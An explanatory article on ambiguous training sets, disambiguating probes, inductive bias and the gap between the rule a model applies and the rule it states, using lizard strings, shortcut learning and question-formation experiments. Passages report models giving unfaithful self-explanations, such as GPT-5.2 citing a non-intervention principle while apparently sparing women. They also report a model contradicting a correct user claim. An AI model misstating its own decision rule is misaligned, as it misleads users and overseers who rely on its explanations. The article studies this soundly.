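# Ambiguous training sets and disambiguating probes: which rule a language model applies, and which rule it says it applies

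## Why one set of labelled examples can fit several rules

A language model can learn to classify text from a handful of labelled examples. Usually two or more rules give every example its correct label, so a model that has seen only those examples could be following any of them. Researchers study this by building an *ambiguous training set*, a set of labelled examples that two or more known rules label correctly, and then testing the model on new inputs that those rules label differently. The model's labels on the new inputs show which rule it follows. Researchers can also ask the model how it classifies, and the rule it claims to follow may be a different one.

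Eight short strings are enough for an illustration.

| String | Label | Contains "lizard"? | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the lizard slept under a warm stone | True | yes | 7 |
| my sister drew a green lizard yesterday | True | yes | 7 |
| a lizard ran across the road | True | yes | 6 |
| nobody in the village feeds that old lizard | True | yes | 8 |
| rain fell all night | False | no | 4 |
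| the baker closed early | False | no | 4 |
| she likes tea | False | no | 3 |
| a boat left the harbour | False | no | 5 |

The keyword rule, "True if the string contains the word 'lizard'", and the length rule, "True if the string has six or more words", both label all 8 examples correctly. Both are *candidate rules*, rules that fit every example in the set, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. "Mentions an animal" and "contains the letter z" are also candidate rules, as are the keyword and length rules joined with "and" or with "or".

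The candidates come apart on strings that have one property without the other:

| Rule | "the lizard hid" (3 words) | "the old clock in the hall stopped at noon" (9 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains "lizard" | True | False |
| Six or more words | False | True |
| Both properties required | False | False |
| Either property enough | True | True |

A new, unlabelled input of this sort is a *disambiguating probe*. Here two probes happen to separate four rules, since each rule gives its own pair of answers. (An actual experiment uses many probes of each type, because a model can get any one string wrong by accident, and it scores each rule by the share of the model's labels that the rule predicts.)

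Probes separate only the rules that someone thought to separate. Neither string above distinguishes "contains 'lizard'" from "contains the letter z", but a string like "the wizard hid" would. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) give two further cases in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, the source of the lizard rule. Ordinary examples of "contains the word 'dog'" don't show whether "DOG" counts. And a model that labels every test string correctly could be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that appears in none of the test strings. They concede that this may seem unlikely, but no finite list of probes rules out every rule of that kind.

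A probe also differs from a borderline case. Strings of five or six words would help locate the threshold of the length rule, but using them for that assumes that length is what matters. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with an old story that it calls a fable. A neural network supposedly learned to spot tanks in a forest, but all the tank photographs were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so it had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A learner that requested labels for pictures with ever finer differences in brightness would find out how bright a "tank" picture has to be, but not that the label was meant to depend on tanks.

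### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

The standard check in machine learning is held-out accuracy. Researchers set aside a random part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and measure how often the model labels the reserved part correctly. Suppose someone collects ten thousand more strings in the same way as the first eight, so that every string has both properties or neither. The keyword rule and the length rule give the same label to each string, so a model that follows either rule scores 100%. Adding more such strings would not distinguish the rules, because that requires a string with one property and not the other.

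*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore fit the training images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, as it would have under any of the three rules. When the researchers broke the link between object and location, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had been going by location.

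D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. They found cases in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records where changing an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, changed behaviour on specially designed tests without affecting held-out performance.

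*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how large the hidden difference can be. The experiment trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs. They were also tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. A model that relies on shared words gets these wrong, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training data were not built to be ambiguous, so the word-overlap rule may not fit every example. That makes this a less strict case of ambiguity than the lizard set, but the held-out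 scores still didn't reveal how much the copies differed.

The type of example also matters in prompts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares two pools of ten labelled pairs each, such as countries matched with sports. Several hidden relations could explain the pairs in the first pool, while the pairs in the second identify the relation more clearly. Accuracy was higher with pairs from the second pool, whether the prompt contained two, four or eight, and the gap generally widened as the number of pairs grew. This is roughly what one would expect if additional ambiguous pairs help little.

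### What settles the choice

There are two ways to give a model a set like the eight strings. In *in-context learning*, the examples go into the prompt (the text the model receives), followed by a new string to label. The model picks up the task from the examples, but its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains an existing model further on the examples, which changes its weights.

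Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, point out that a prompt with few examples (they used 16) does not fully specify most tasks. In their opening illustration, positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labelled 0, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. The probe is a positive restaurant review, which would be labelled 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic. They attributed the small number of examples to the limited length of prompts. Prompts can now be much longer, but the ambiguity remains if every added review is again a positive film review or a negative restaurant review.

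Since the examples support both rules equally, something about the learner has to decide between them. This is its *inductive bias*, the tendency to prefer one rule over another when the examples fit both. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any would have no grounds for labelling a new string. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears that it is a "blick". The word could mean triangle or blue object, and a learner that leans towards shape will choose the first meaning, while one that leans towards colour will choose the second.

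The bias can come from the model's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type built for images, could not have taken the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons task, so the same pictures would have led it to some other rule. The bias can also depend on whether the model sees the examples in a prompt or is fine-tuned on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) presented the same new information to models in each way and found that they generalized differently. So a model that reads eight strings in a prompt may follow a different rule than it would after fine-tuning on them.

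### The intended, the applied and the stated rule

Three rules are now in play, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The *intended rule* is the one the experimenter had in mind when labelling the examples. Even if it is clear to the experimenter, the examples may not identify it, because any other candidate rule would have produced the same labels.

The *applied rule* is the candidate rule that best predicts the model's labels on the probes. It describes the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. For example, a model may be responding to the number of characters, but its applied rule is still "six or more words" if that candidate predicts its labels best.

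The *stated rule* is the one the model gives in words, or picks from a list, when someone asks how it classifies.

Suppose the experimenter labelled the eight strings with the keyword in mind. A model that sorts by length has missed the task, even if it correctly reports that it sorts by length. If it instead reports that it looks for "lizard", the report is false but will sound right, because it matches what the experimenter meant and fits all eight examples. Checking the report against the examples cannot expose the mistake, because every candidate rule fits them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws a related distinction between a *plausible* explanation, which people find convincing, and a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

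The rule a model applies can also differ from the intended one outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. More recently, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied what language models learn by accident from the training that turns them into assistants. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Its developers presumably intended it to contradict users who are wrong, but the rule it applied here seems to depend on how the question looks. Murray and colleagues could not observe directly which feature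 of the wording was responsible, but they argue that training data often show that a behaviour should occur without showing when it should not, which leaves room for several rules.

For any model and any ambiguous training set, we can ask which of the candidate rules the model applies and whether it states that same rule. Probes can answer the first question. The second takes more than comparing the stated rule with the applied one, because a model might name the right rule by guessing from the examples, as anyone who saw them could.

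### Where the design comes from, and why a wrong answer matters

The design comes from an argument about how children learn language. An English speaker could turn a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?", but they give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?". Noam Chomsky held that children may never hear questions that distinguish the two rules and still settle on the second, and he inferred that they must be born with a constraint that favours it. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Other linguists dispute his claim about what children hear, but the situation he described can be set up as an experiment. In *Revisiting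 the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained neural networks on statements and questions, left out every question that distinguishes the rules, and then tested the networks on those questions. Researchers on shortcut learning have studied the same problem in image and text classifiers, and Song, Li and colleagues (2024) survey its extension to examples in prompts in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*.

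The stated rule matters because people use explanations to predict what a model will do next. Suppose a user believes the model that sorts by length but says it sorts by "lizard". The user will predict its label correctly when a string has both properties or neither, and wrongly when it has only one. If testing includes no strings with only one property, the explanation will look perfect. If such strings make up 30% of later use, the user will be wrong 30% of the time, always in cases where knowing the actual rule would have helped.

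In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. Five language models guessed how each of 18 others would answer a slightly altered question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The explanations reduced wrong guesses by 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five guessing models to the wrong prediction.

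One of these cases has the same structure as the lizard example. In a driving dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went straight on, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of taking no active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. The first answer fits two rules, "do not intervene" and "spare the women", and the swapped dilemma is a probe that separates them. Only "spare the women", which GPT-5.2 did not state, fits both answers. Mayne and colleagues sampled one answer per question, so a single reversal could be chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

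## How probes are built and what they can identify

To build an ambiguous training set and its probes, an experimenter chooses two properties and sorts strings by whether they have each one. With the keyword and length rules from the lizard example, the strings fall into four groups.

| | Six or more words | Fewer than six words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains "lizard" | Ambiguous set, labelled True | Keyword-only probe |
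| Does not contain "lizard" | Length-only probe | Ambiguous set, labelled False |

The strings can come from existing text or from a generator. Si and colleagues used existing text, such as film reviews from IMDb and restaurant reviews from Yelp. These already had sentiment labels, and a few lines of code can check whether a review exceeds some length, ends in an exclamation mark or contains the word "food". Sherburn and colleagues instead wrote a program that puts together five random words. A generator makes it easy to fill all four groups and hold everything else constant, but its strings don't read like anything a person would write. Real reviews have the opposite problem, since any property may come bundled with others that nobody listed. (Long reviews might contain more complaints, for example.)

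### The probe score

Si and colleagues state the design formally. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two rules, each a function that takes a text $x$ and returns 0 or 1. Every labelled example $(x, y)$ satisfies

$$y = h_1(x) = h_2(x),$$

and every probe satisfies

$$h_1(x) \neq h_2(x).$$

A model that has seen the examples acts as a third function, $f$, which also returns 0 or 1. The *probe score* of a rule $h$ is the share of the $n$ probes on which the model's label matches that rule:

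$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = h(x_i)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they don't. Si and colleagues call this quantity *h-accuracy*.

The two rules' scores always add up to 100%. There are only two labels, and the rules disagree on every probe, so each label the model gives matches exactly one rule. If the keyword rule scores 80%, the length rule scores 20%.

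This stops being true with three or more labels, because the model can then give an answer that matches neither rule. The same problem arises in image research, where a common test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure of *shape bias*, which is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Suppose a network answers "boat" for 3 pictures out of 100, "chair" for 7, and something else for the other 90. Its shape bias is 30%, the same as for a network that answers "boat" 30 times and "chair" 70 times, even though the first network mostly followed neither cue.

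The labelled examples and the probes are also both balanced. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, eight of the 16 labelled examples had label 0 and eight had label 1. Half of the probes had $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, and the other half had the reverse. Balancing the probes keeps a model's bias towards one label from being mistaken for use of a rule. A model that answers True to everything matches the keyword rule on all keyword-only probes and on no length-only probes. With equal numbers of each, it scores 50% for the keyword rule. If 90% of the probes were keyword-only, it would score 90%, even though its answers don't depend on the keyword.

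Language models tend to favour the label that appears most often or last in the prompt. Si and colleagues therefore shuffled the examples and calibrated the labels, which means correcting for a model's general tendency to give one label more than the other.

### What the score measures

Bayes' theorem shows what the probes can reveal about a learner. Suppose the learner starts with some degree of belief in each rule and updates it on the labelled examples $D$. Its odds between the rules are then

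$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how well the two rules predict the labels. In an ambiguous set both rules predict every label, so this fraction equals 1 and the odds after seeing the examples are the same as the odds before. This holds for any number of examples, even if the learner allows for mistakes in the labels. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of all $n$ labels is $0.95^n$ under either rule, so the fraction is still 1.

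A labelled example on which the rules disagree has a different effect. If "the lizard hid" is labelled True, the fraction is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19 to 1 in favour of the keyword rule. A learner that started at 100 to 1 against the keyword rule would favour it after two such examples.

So the learner's behaviour on the probes reflects a preference it had before it saw the labels. A language model need not do any such calculation, and its "prior" here is another name for its inductive bias.

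This argument assumes that the learner takes the strings as given and learns only from their labels. A learner might also infer something from which strings were chosen. If someone had picked strings at random and labelled them by length, all four long ones would be unlikely to mention a lizard. If someone had picked lizard sentences to illustrate the keyword rule, it would be less surprising for all four to have six or more words, since plenty of sentences do. For a learner that reasons this way, the choice of strings is some evidence for the keyword rule, and the probes measure the combined effect of this inference and the learner's prior preference.

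The score is also a poor measure of how strong the preference is. Si and colleagues took the label to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model scores 100% whether it gives the keyword rule's answer a probability of 51% or 99% on every probe. To measure the strength, an experimenter has to record the probabilities as well.

A model with a high keyword score may still be sensitive to length. For example, it might follow the keyword on every probe but be a little more confident about "lizard" strings when they are long. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that pictures with conflicting cues show which cue wins, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that answers by texture may still represent shape in its intermediate layers.

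### Four rules fit, and two of them score 50%

The formal set-up has two rules, but the section on the lizard strings had four. Two yes-or-no properties can combine in four ways. The ambiguous set shows the labels for two of these combinations (both properties and neither property) and leaves the other two open. Each open combination can be True or False, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the set: keyword, length, both together, and either one.

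With $k$ properties that always go together in the examples, there are $2^k$ combinations, of which the examples show two. The number of rules that fit is therefore

$$2^{(2^k - 2)}$$

For three properties this gives 64 rules, and for four it gives 16,384. The formula holds only if every combination of properties is possible. If "contains the letter z" were added as a third property in the lizard example, only six of the eight combinations would be possible, because every string that contains "lizard" also contains a z. There would then be 16 rules instead of 64.

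The probe score can't distinguish between the two extra rules in the simplest case. A model that requires both properties answers False to every probe, which matches the keyword rule on the length-only probes but not on the keyword-only probes, so it scores 50%. A model that accepts either property answers True to every probe and also scores 50%. A model that guesses, or that follows the keyword on some strings and the length on others, scores about 50% too. The table adds two columns that help to tell these cases apart.

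| What the model does | True on keyword-only probes | True on length-only probes | Keyword score, all probes pooled | Accuracy on new strings with both properties or neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the keyword rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the length rule | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Requires both properties | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Accepts either property | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
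| Uses the keyword for a random half of strings, length for the rest | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 100% |
| Guesses | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Always answers True | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A little algebra shows what pooling throws away. Let $a$ be the share of keyword-only probes that the model labels True, and $b$ the share of length-only probes that it labels True. The model matches the keyword rule on a share $a$ of the first type and $1 - b$ of the second, so with equal numbers of each

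$$\text{score}(\text{keyword}) = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

The score depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so a model with $a = b = 0$ gets the same score as one with $a = b = 1$, even though the two give opposite answers to every probe. Si and colleagues read a score of 0.5 as the absence of a strong bias towards either feature. That is correct, but a model that strictly requires both features also scores 0.5, and it follows a definite rule. For this reason, $a$ and $b$ should be reported separately.

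They should also include accuracy on new ambiguous strings, which shows whether a model is guessing or always giving the same answer, though it can't show which candidate rule the model applies.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) describes another way a learner can end up at 50%. The learner may compare each new item with the examples it remembers instead of applying a rule. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and then has to name a green circle. The green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the fep, so a learner that goes by overall similarity has no reason to prefer either name. A learner that uses only one feature, with no bias towards colour or shape, is also equally likely to choose either name, so this probe can't distinguish the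 two kinds of learner.

Their solution is to add an example, a purple diamond called a "fep". Diamonds now have both names, so shape alone can't be the rule. A learner that looks for the simplest rule should switch to colour and call the green circle a dax. But the purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle, so a learner that relies on similarity is as undecided as before. Dasgupta and colleagues compare performance here with performance when the learner has seen no circles, and treat a drop as a sign of similarity-based learning. They checked the measure on simulated points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only learn a simple boundary, showed no drop. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to stored examples, showed a large drop, and small neural networks showed an intermediate one.

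A weakness of their design is that it tests only one held-out combination, the green circle. Under the rules "green" and "green or diamond", the green circle is a dax, while under "diamond" and "green and diamond" it is a fep. The test can therefore only narrow the four rules down to two.

A complete test needs more types of probe as the number of properties grows. Three properties leave six open combinations, and an experimenter needs probes of all six types to separate all 64 rules. A smaller test uses only probes with exactly one of the properties. These would settle how the classifier treats three of the six open combinations, leaving eight possible rules that differ in how they treat strings with exactly two of the properties. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar requirement for image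 generators. When attributes occur only in fixed combinations, the data can't show which attribute accounts for a change, and separating them takes a reference case plus cases that vary one attribute at a time.

### How many probes, and how many sets of examples

A score from a limited number of probes has a sampling error. For $n$ independent probes and a true score of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 probes and $p = 0.5$, this is 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction. A score of 58% on 100 probes is therefore compatible with no preference. If the two types of probe are reported separately, with 50 of each, the interval for each type extends about 14 points in each direction. Si and colleagues used 1,200 probes, which reduces the margin for the pooled score to about 3 points.

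These figures account only for chance variation in which probes were drawn. In a prompt experiment, all the probes in one run follow the same labelled examples, and another set of examples might lead the model to follow the other rule. Si and colleagues sampled three sets of examples for each comparison, averaged the scores, and showed the standard deviation across the three. Suppose a model follows the keyword rule after two of the sets and the length rule after the third. Its average is 67%, which looks like a mild preference for the keyword, although the model followed one rule completely in each run. Readers could detect this from the large standard deviation, but not from thousands of additional probes on one set of examples. Three sets are enough to notice swings of that size, but they give only a crude estimate of how often the model follows each rule.

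### How probes go wrong

Probes can fail to separate the intended rules from another rule that nobody considered. An example is Zorro, a collection of sentence pairs that tests grammar in language models trained on speech addressed to children. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The pairs are supposed to show whether the model has learned how sentences are structured.

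In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules that ignore sentence structure. These rules solved 14 of Zorro's 23 types of sentence pair perfectly. For one type, the rule was to choose the sentence whose third-last word was "the". For another, it was to choose the sentence that contained "more" or "fewer". Across all of Zorro, the rules got 94% of pairs right. The rules did less well on BLiMP, the older and more varied collection on which Zorro was modelled, with perfect results on 14 of 67 types and an average of 84%.

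Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trace the problem to templates. A program generated the sentences by filling slots in a fixed pattern, so sentences of one type shared the pattern's quirks. Even in the BLiMP pairs meant to be hard, which have an extra noun between the subject and its verb, the subject was always the first noun, so matching the verb to the first noun would give the right answer. They argue that a high score is inconclusive if there is an unintended way to get it, but they don't claim that language models use such a rule.

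Zorro doesn't involve an ambiguous training set, but the same danger exists for the lizard strings. Every keyword-only probe mentions an animal. If none of the length-only probes does, a score of 100% for the keyword rule is equally consistent with the rule "mentions an animal". Adding short strings about frogs and horses would distinguish the two rules. An experimenter can check any probe set for this problem in minutes, without a language model, by writing down a few dozen crude rules, keeping those that fit the labelled examples, and seeing whether any of them predicts the same answers to the probes as the favoured rule.

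Changing one property may also change another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises this objection to the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The part meant to supply only texture also contains colour, contours and pieces of silhouettes, so an answer counted as "texture" might be a response to colour or even to local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the outline of the object that supplies the texture is still visible.

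A text probe can easily change letter case unintentionally. For example, a keyword-only probe that puts "Lizard" at the start of a short string introduces a capital letter as well as a new length. Sherburn and colleagues altered strings in 15 ways and recorded how often each alteration succeeded against GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Success seems to mean that the model's label no longer matched the rule. Changing the case of a word succeeded 64% of the time, and adding words succeeded 34% of the time. GPT-3 already mislabelled about 26% of unaltered strings, averaged over the 29 rules, so adding words did little additional harm. The dataset treats "dOG" as a different word from "dog", which ordinary examples don't reveal, so the high figure for letter case doesn't necessarily mean that the capitals confused GPT-3.

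A model may also respond to a probe's novelty instead of to either rule, because each probe has a combination of properties that never occurs in the labelled examples. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. (The watermark gives the wrong answer for a fifth of the pictures, so this set is not fully ambiguous.) When the watermark appeared on half of each class, the networks' AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The networks had clearly been relying on the watermark. But networks that had seen no watermarks in training, and so could not have learned to connect them with dogs, also got slightly worse on the same pictures, from 0.90 to 0.87.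 A small fall in performance on altered inputs is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, unless it is larger than the fall for a model that never had the chance to learn one.

For a language model with examples in its prompt, novelty is probably less of a concern when the probes are ordinary text rather than strings of random words. The prompt may contain no positive restaurant reviews, but the model's earlier training will have included many.

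Finally, a model may follow one rule because it can't follow the other. If it can't reliably tell five words from six, a high keyword score is little evidence of which rule it would prefer if it could apply both. Si and colleagues left out smaller models partly because these often did no better than chance on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the model a second set of examples that fits only the length rule, then testing it on the same probes. If it now labels the probes by length, it was already able to use that rule.

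### What a perfect score leaves open

Even if the probes had none of these faults and a model matched the keyword rule on all 100 of them, the "lizard or zyrpluk" rule from Sherburn and colleagues would still fit its answers, as would countless others. For example, reversing the keyword rule's answer for any one string outside the probe set produces a different rule that fits equally well.

Most of these rules are too contrived to take seriously, but that judgement comes from our prior about which rules are likely, not from the probes. The probes can support a statistical claim. Suppose the experimenter draws 100 probes at random from a large collection, and the model departs from the keyword rule on 3% of the strings in that collection. The chance that the model follows the rule on all 100 probes is then $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. A perfect result on 100 probes is therefore good evidence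 that the model departs from the rule on less than about 3% of the collection. It is no evidence about kinds of strings that the collection lacks, such as strings in capitals or in Spanish.

As a practical standard, Sherburn and colleagues require the known rule to predict at least 90% of a model's labels on types of alteration that were absent from its training. This is harder to meet for some types of alteration than others. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on all alterations except one, it met the standard for all ten rules if the missing alteration was an instruction inserted into the string, but for only three if it was Markdown formatting, such as asterisks around a word.

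Feature-attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer, can't replace probes. Clark and colleagues applied five popular attribution methods to their cat and dog networks. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned to the watermarked area. It made a difference of only 2% to 3% whether the watermark had been a clue to the class in training or had appeared equally often on cats and dogs.

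## Models trained or fine-tuned on ambiguous examples

An experimenter who trains a small network from scratch controls all of its training data, so the network's behaviour on the probes can't come from other text, which is always possible with a commercial language model. The best-studied experiments of this kind use English questions, the case Chomsky raised in discussing how children learn language.

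In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy and colleagues generated sentences from an artificial grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should repeat it or turn it into a question. Every question in the training data fit both rules that Chomsky had contrasted. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary, and the *hierarchical rule* moves the main clause's auxiliary.

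| | Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | the newts do see my yak who does fly | do the newts see my yak who does fly? | do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
| Probe | the newts who don't fly do see my yak | don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

The networks rarely got a whole probe question right under either rule, because they cut sentences short or mixed up similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word. Most types of network began at least 98% of their questions with one of the two auxiliaries, so the first-word score works much like the probe score for two rules.

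They tested three kinds of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. They also varied attention, which lets the network look back at individual input words, selected by position or by content. The table gives the share of probes on which the network moved the main auxiliary, as a median over 100 training runs.

| Type of network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
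| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recurrent network | failed the training task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs, which engineers often treat as interchangeable, favored opposite rules when they used attention by position. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to the fact that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no limit. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered the score from 78% to 54%. They suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and a network that counts words can easily find the first auxiliary.

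A second task shows that the GRU with attention by position has no general preference for sentence structure. The network turned past-tense sentences into the present, and its training examples fit two rules, one in which the verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the most recent noun. For the probe "my zebra by the yaks swam", the first rule gives "swims" and the second gives "swim". Every recurrent network in the table that learned this task agreed with the most recent noun on at least 96% of probes. Only a network whose connections followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence chose the hierarchical rule (here, agreement with the subject) in both tasks, with scores of 99% and 94%.

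McCoy and colleagues also checked that the networks could learn the rule they had not learned from the ambiguous sets. They trained GRUs without attention, and the tree-based networks, on sets that fit only one rule. On questions, both kinds of network reached 100% first-word accuracy on whichever rule the data supported. On tense, the GRUs reached 91% and the tree-based networks 99%. The results on the ambiguous sets therefore reflected the networks' biases rather than an inability to learn the other rule.

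Another of their experiments shows how easily a training set can stop being ambiguous. They trained a GRU on both tasks at once, keeping the tense task ambiguous and making the question task clearly hierarchical. The hierarchical score on tense rose from 4% to 17%, and to 99% once the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries. McCoy and colleagues doubt that the network transferred a general idea about grammar from the question task to the tense task, because the question data also contained sentences that directly show the agreement rule. In "my zebras by the yak do read", for example, "do" agrees with "zebras" and not with "yak".

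### How the rest of the training data tips the choice

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this influence in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They kept every training question ambiguous and varied only the statements that the model had to copy. In some, a clause separated the subject from its verb (*centre embedding*), as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". In others, any extra clause came at the end. They trained models on each version of the data with the same 50 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples.

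Every run reached 100% accuracy on new ambiguous questions. On the probes, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements had no centre embedding, but runs strongly favoured it when every copied statement had centre embedding. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with ones without it made runs much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

At the opposite end there was a surprise. With 99% of the statements of the simpler type and 1% centre-embedded, the models consistently scored 0%, which means that they followed the linear rule. With the last 1% removed, they scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would give, and followed neither rule. Qin and colleagues connect this to variety. They counted the distinct grammatical structures among the copied statements and, for centre-embedded statements, found three outcomes:

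- With fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen in the statements, but not to others.
- With roughly 5 to 20, training was unstable.
- With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

The pattern was similar for data that favoured the linear rule.

To measure instability, they tested each model on the probes every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change between one test and the next:

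$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}|$$

Here $Acc_t$ is the share of probes answered by the hierarchical rule at test $t$, and $T$ is the set of tests. The value is near zero for a run that settles early and high for one that swings between the rules. The final score of a swinging run depends on when training stops. In five mixtures of the two types of statement, every stable run ended at either 100% or 0%. The mixture changed how likely each outcome was, and a more even mixture produced more runs that settled on neither rule.

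The rule a model applies also depends on how long it is trained. On the original data from McCoy and colleagues, all runs first went to 0% on the probes, and some later began to climb, often with large swings. This may explain an earlier disagreement that Qin and colleagues recount. Two groups had concluded that transformers generalize linearly, and Murty and colleagues replied in 2023 that those groups had stopped training too soon. Accuracy on ordinary held-out questions can't show whether training has stopped too soon, because it is already perfect by then.

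These results don't necessarily contradict the Bayesian argument that more ambiguous examples leave a learner's preference between the rules unchanged, because that argument covers only learning from labels. In the tense task, Qin and colleagues used only ambiguous sentences and varied the share with centre embedding. At 5%, most runs did worse than chance on probes in which a phrase like "behind the peacocks" separated subject and verb. At 50%, most runs followed the hierarchical rule on these probes and on centre-embedded ones. These transformers learned to predict every word, including the words of the input. Qin and colleagues argue that tracking sentence structure predicts centre-embedded sentences more efficiently, so the inputs could favour a rule even though the answers didn't. This fits a finding they cite from Ahuja and colleagues (2024) that models generalized hierarchically only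 when trained to predict text.

### The same data and different seeds

In all these experiments, some of the variation came from the random seed alone. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, the simple recurrent network with content-based attention had a median score of 64%, but individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied such differences across 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. A counting rule labels a string True if it has as many opening as closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither. Every properly nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the only possible probes are strings such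 as "())(", which are True by counting and False by nesting.

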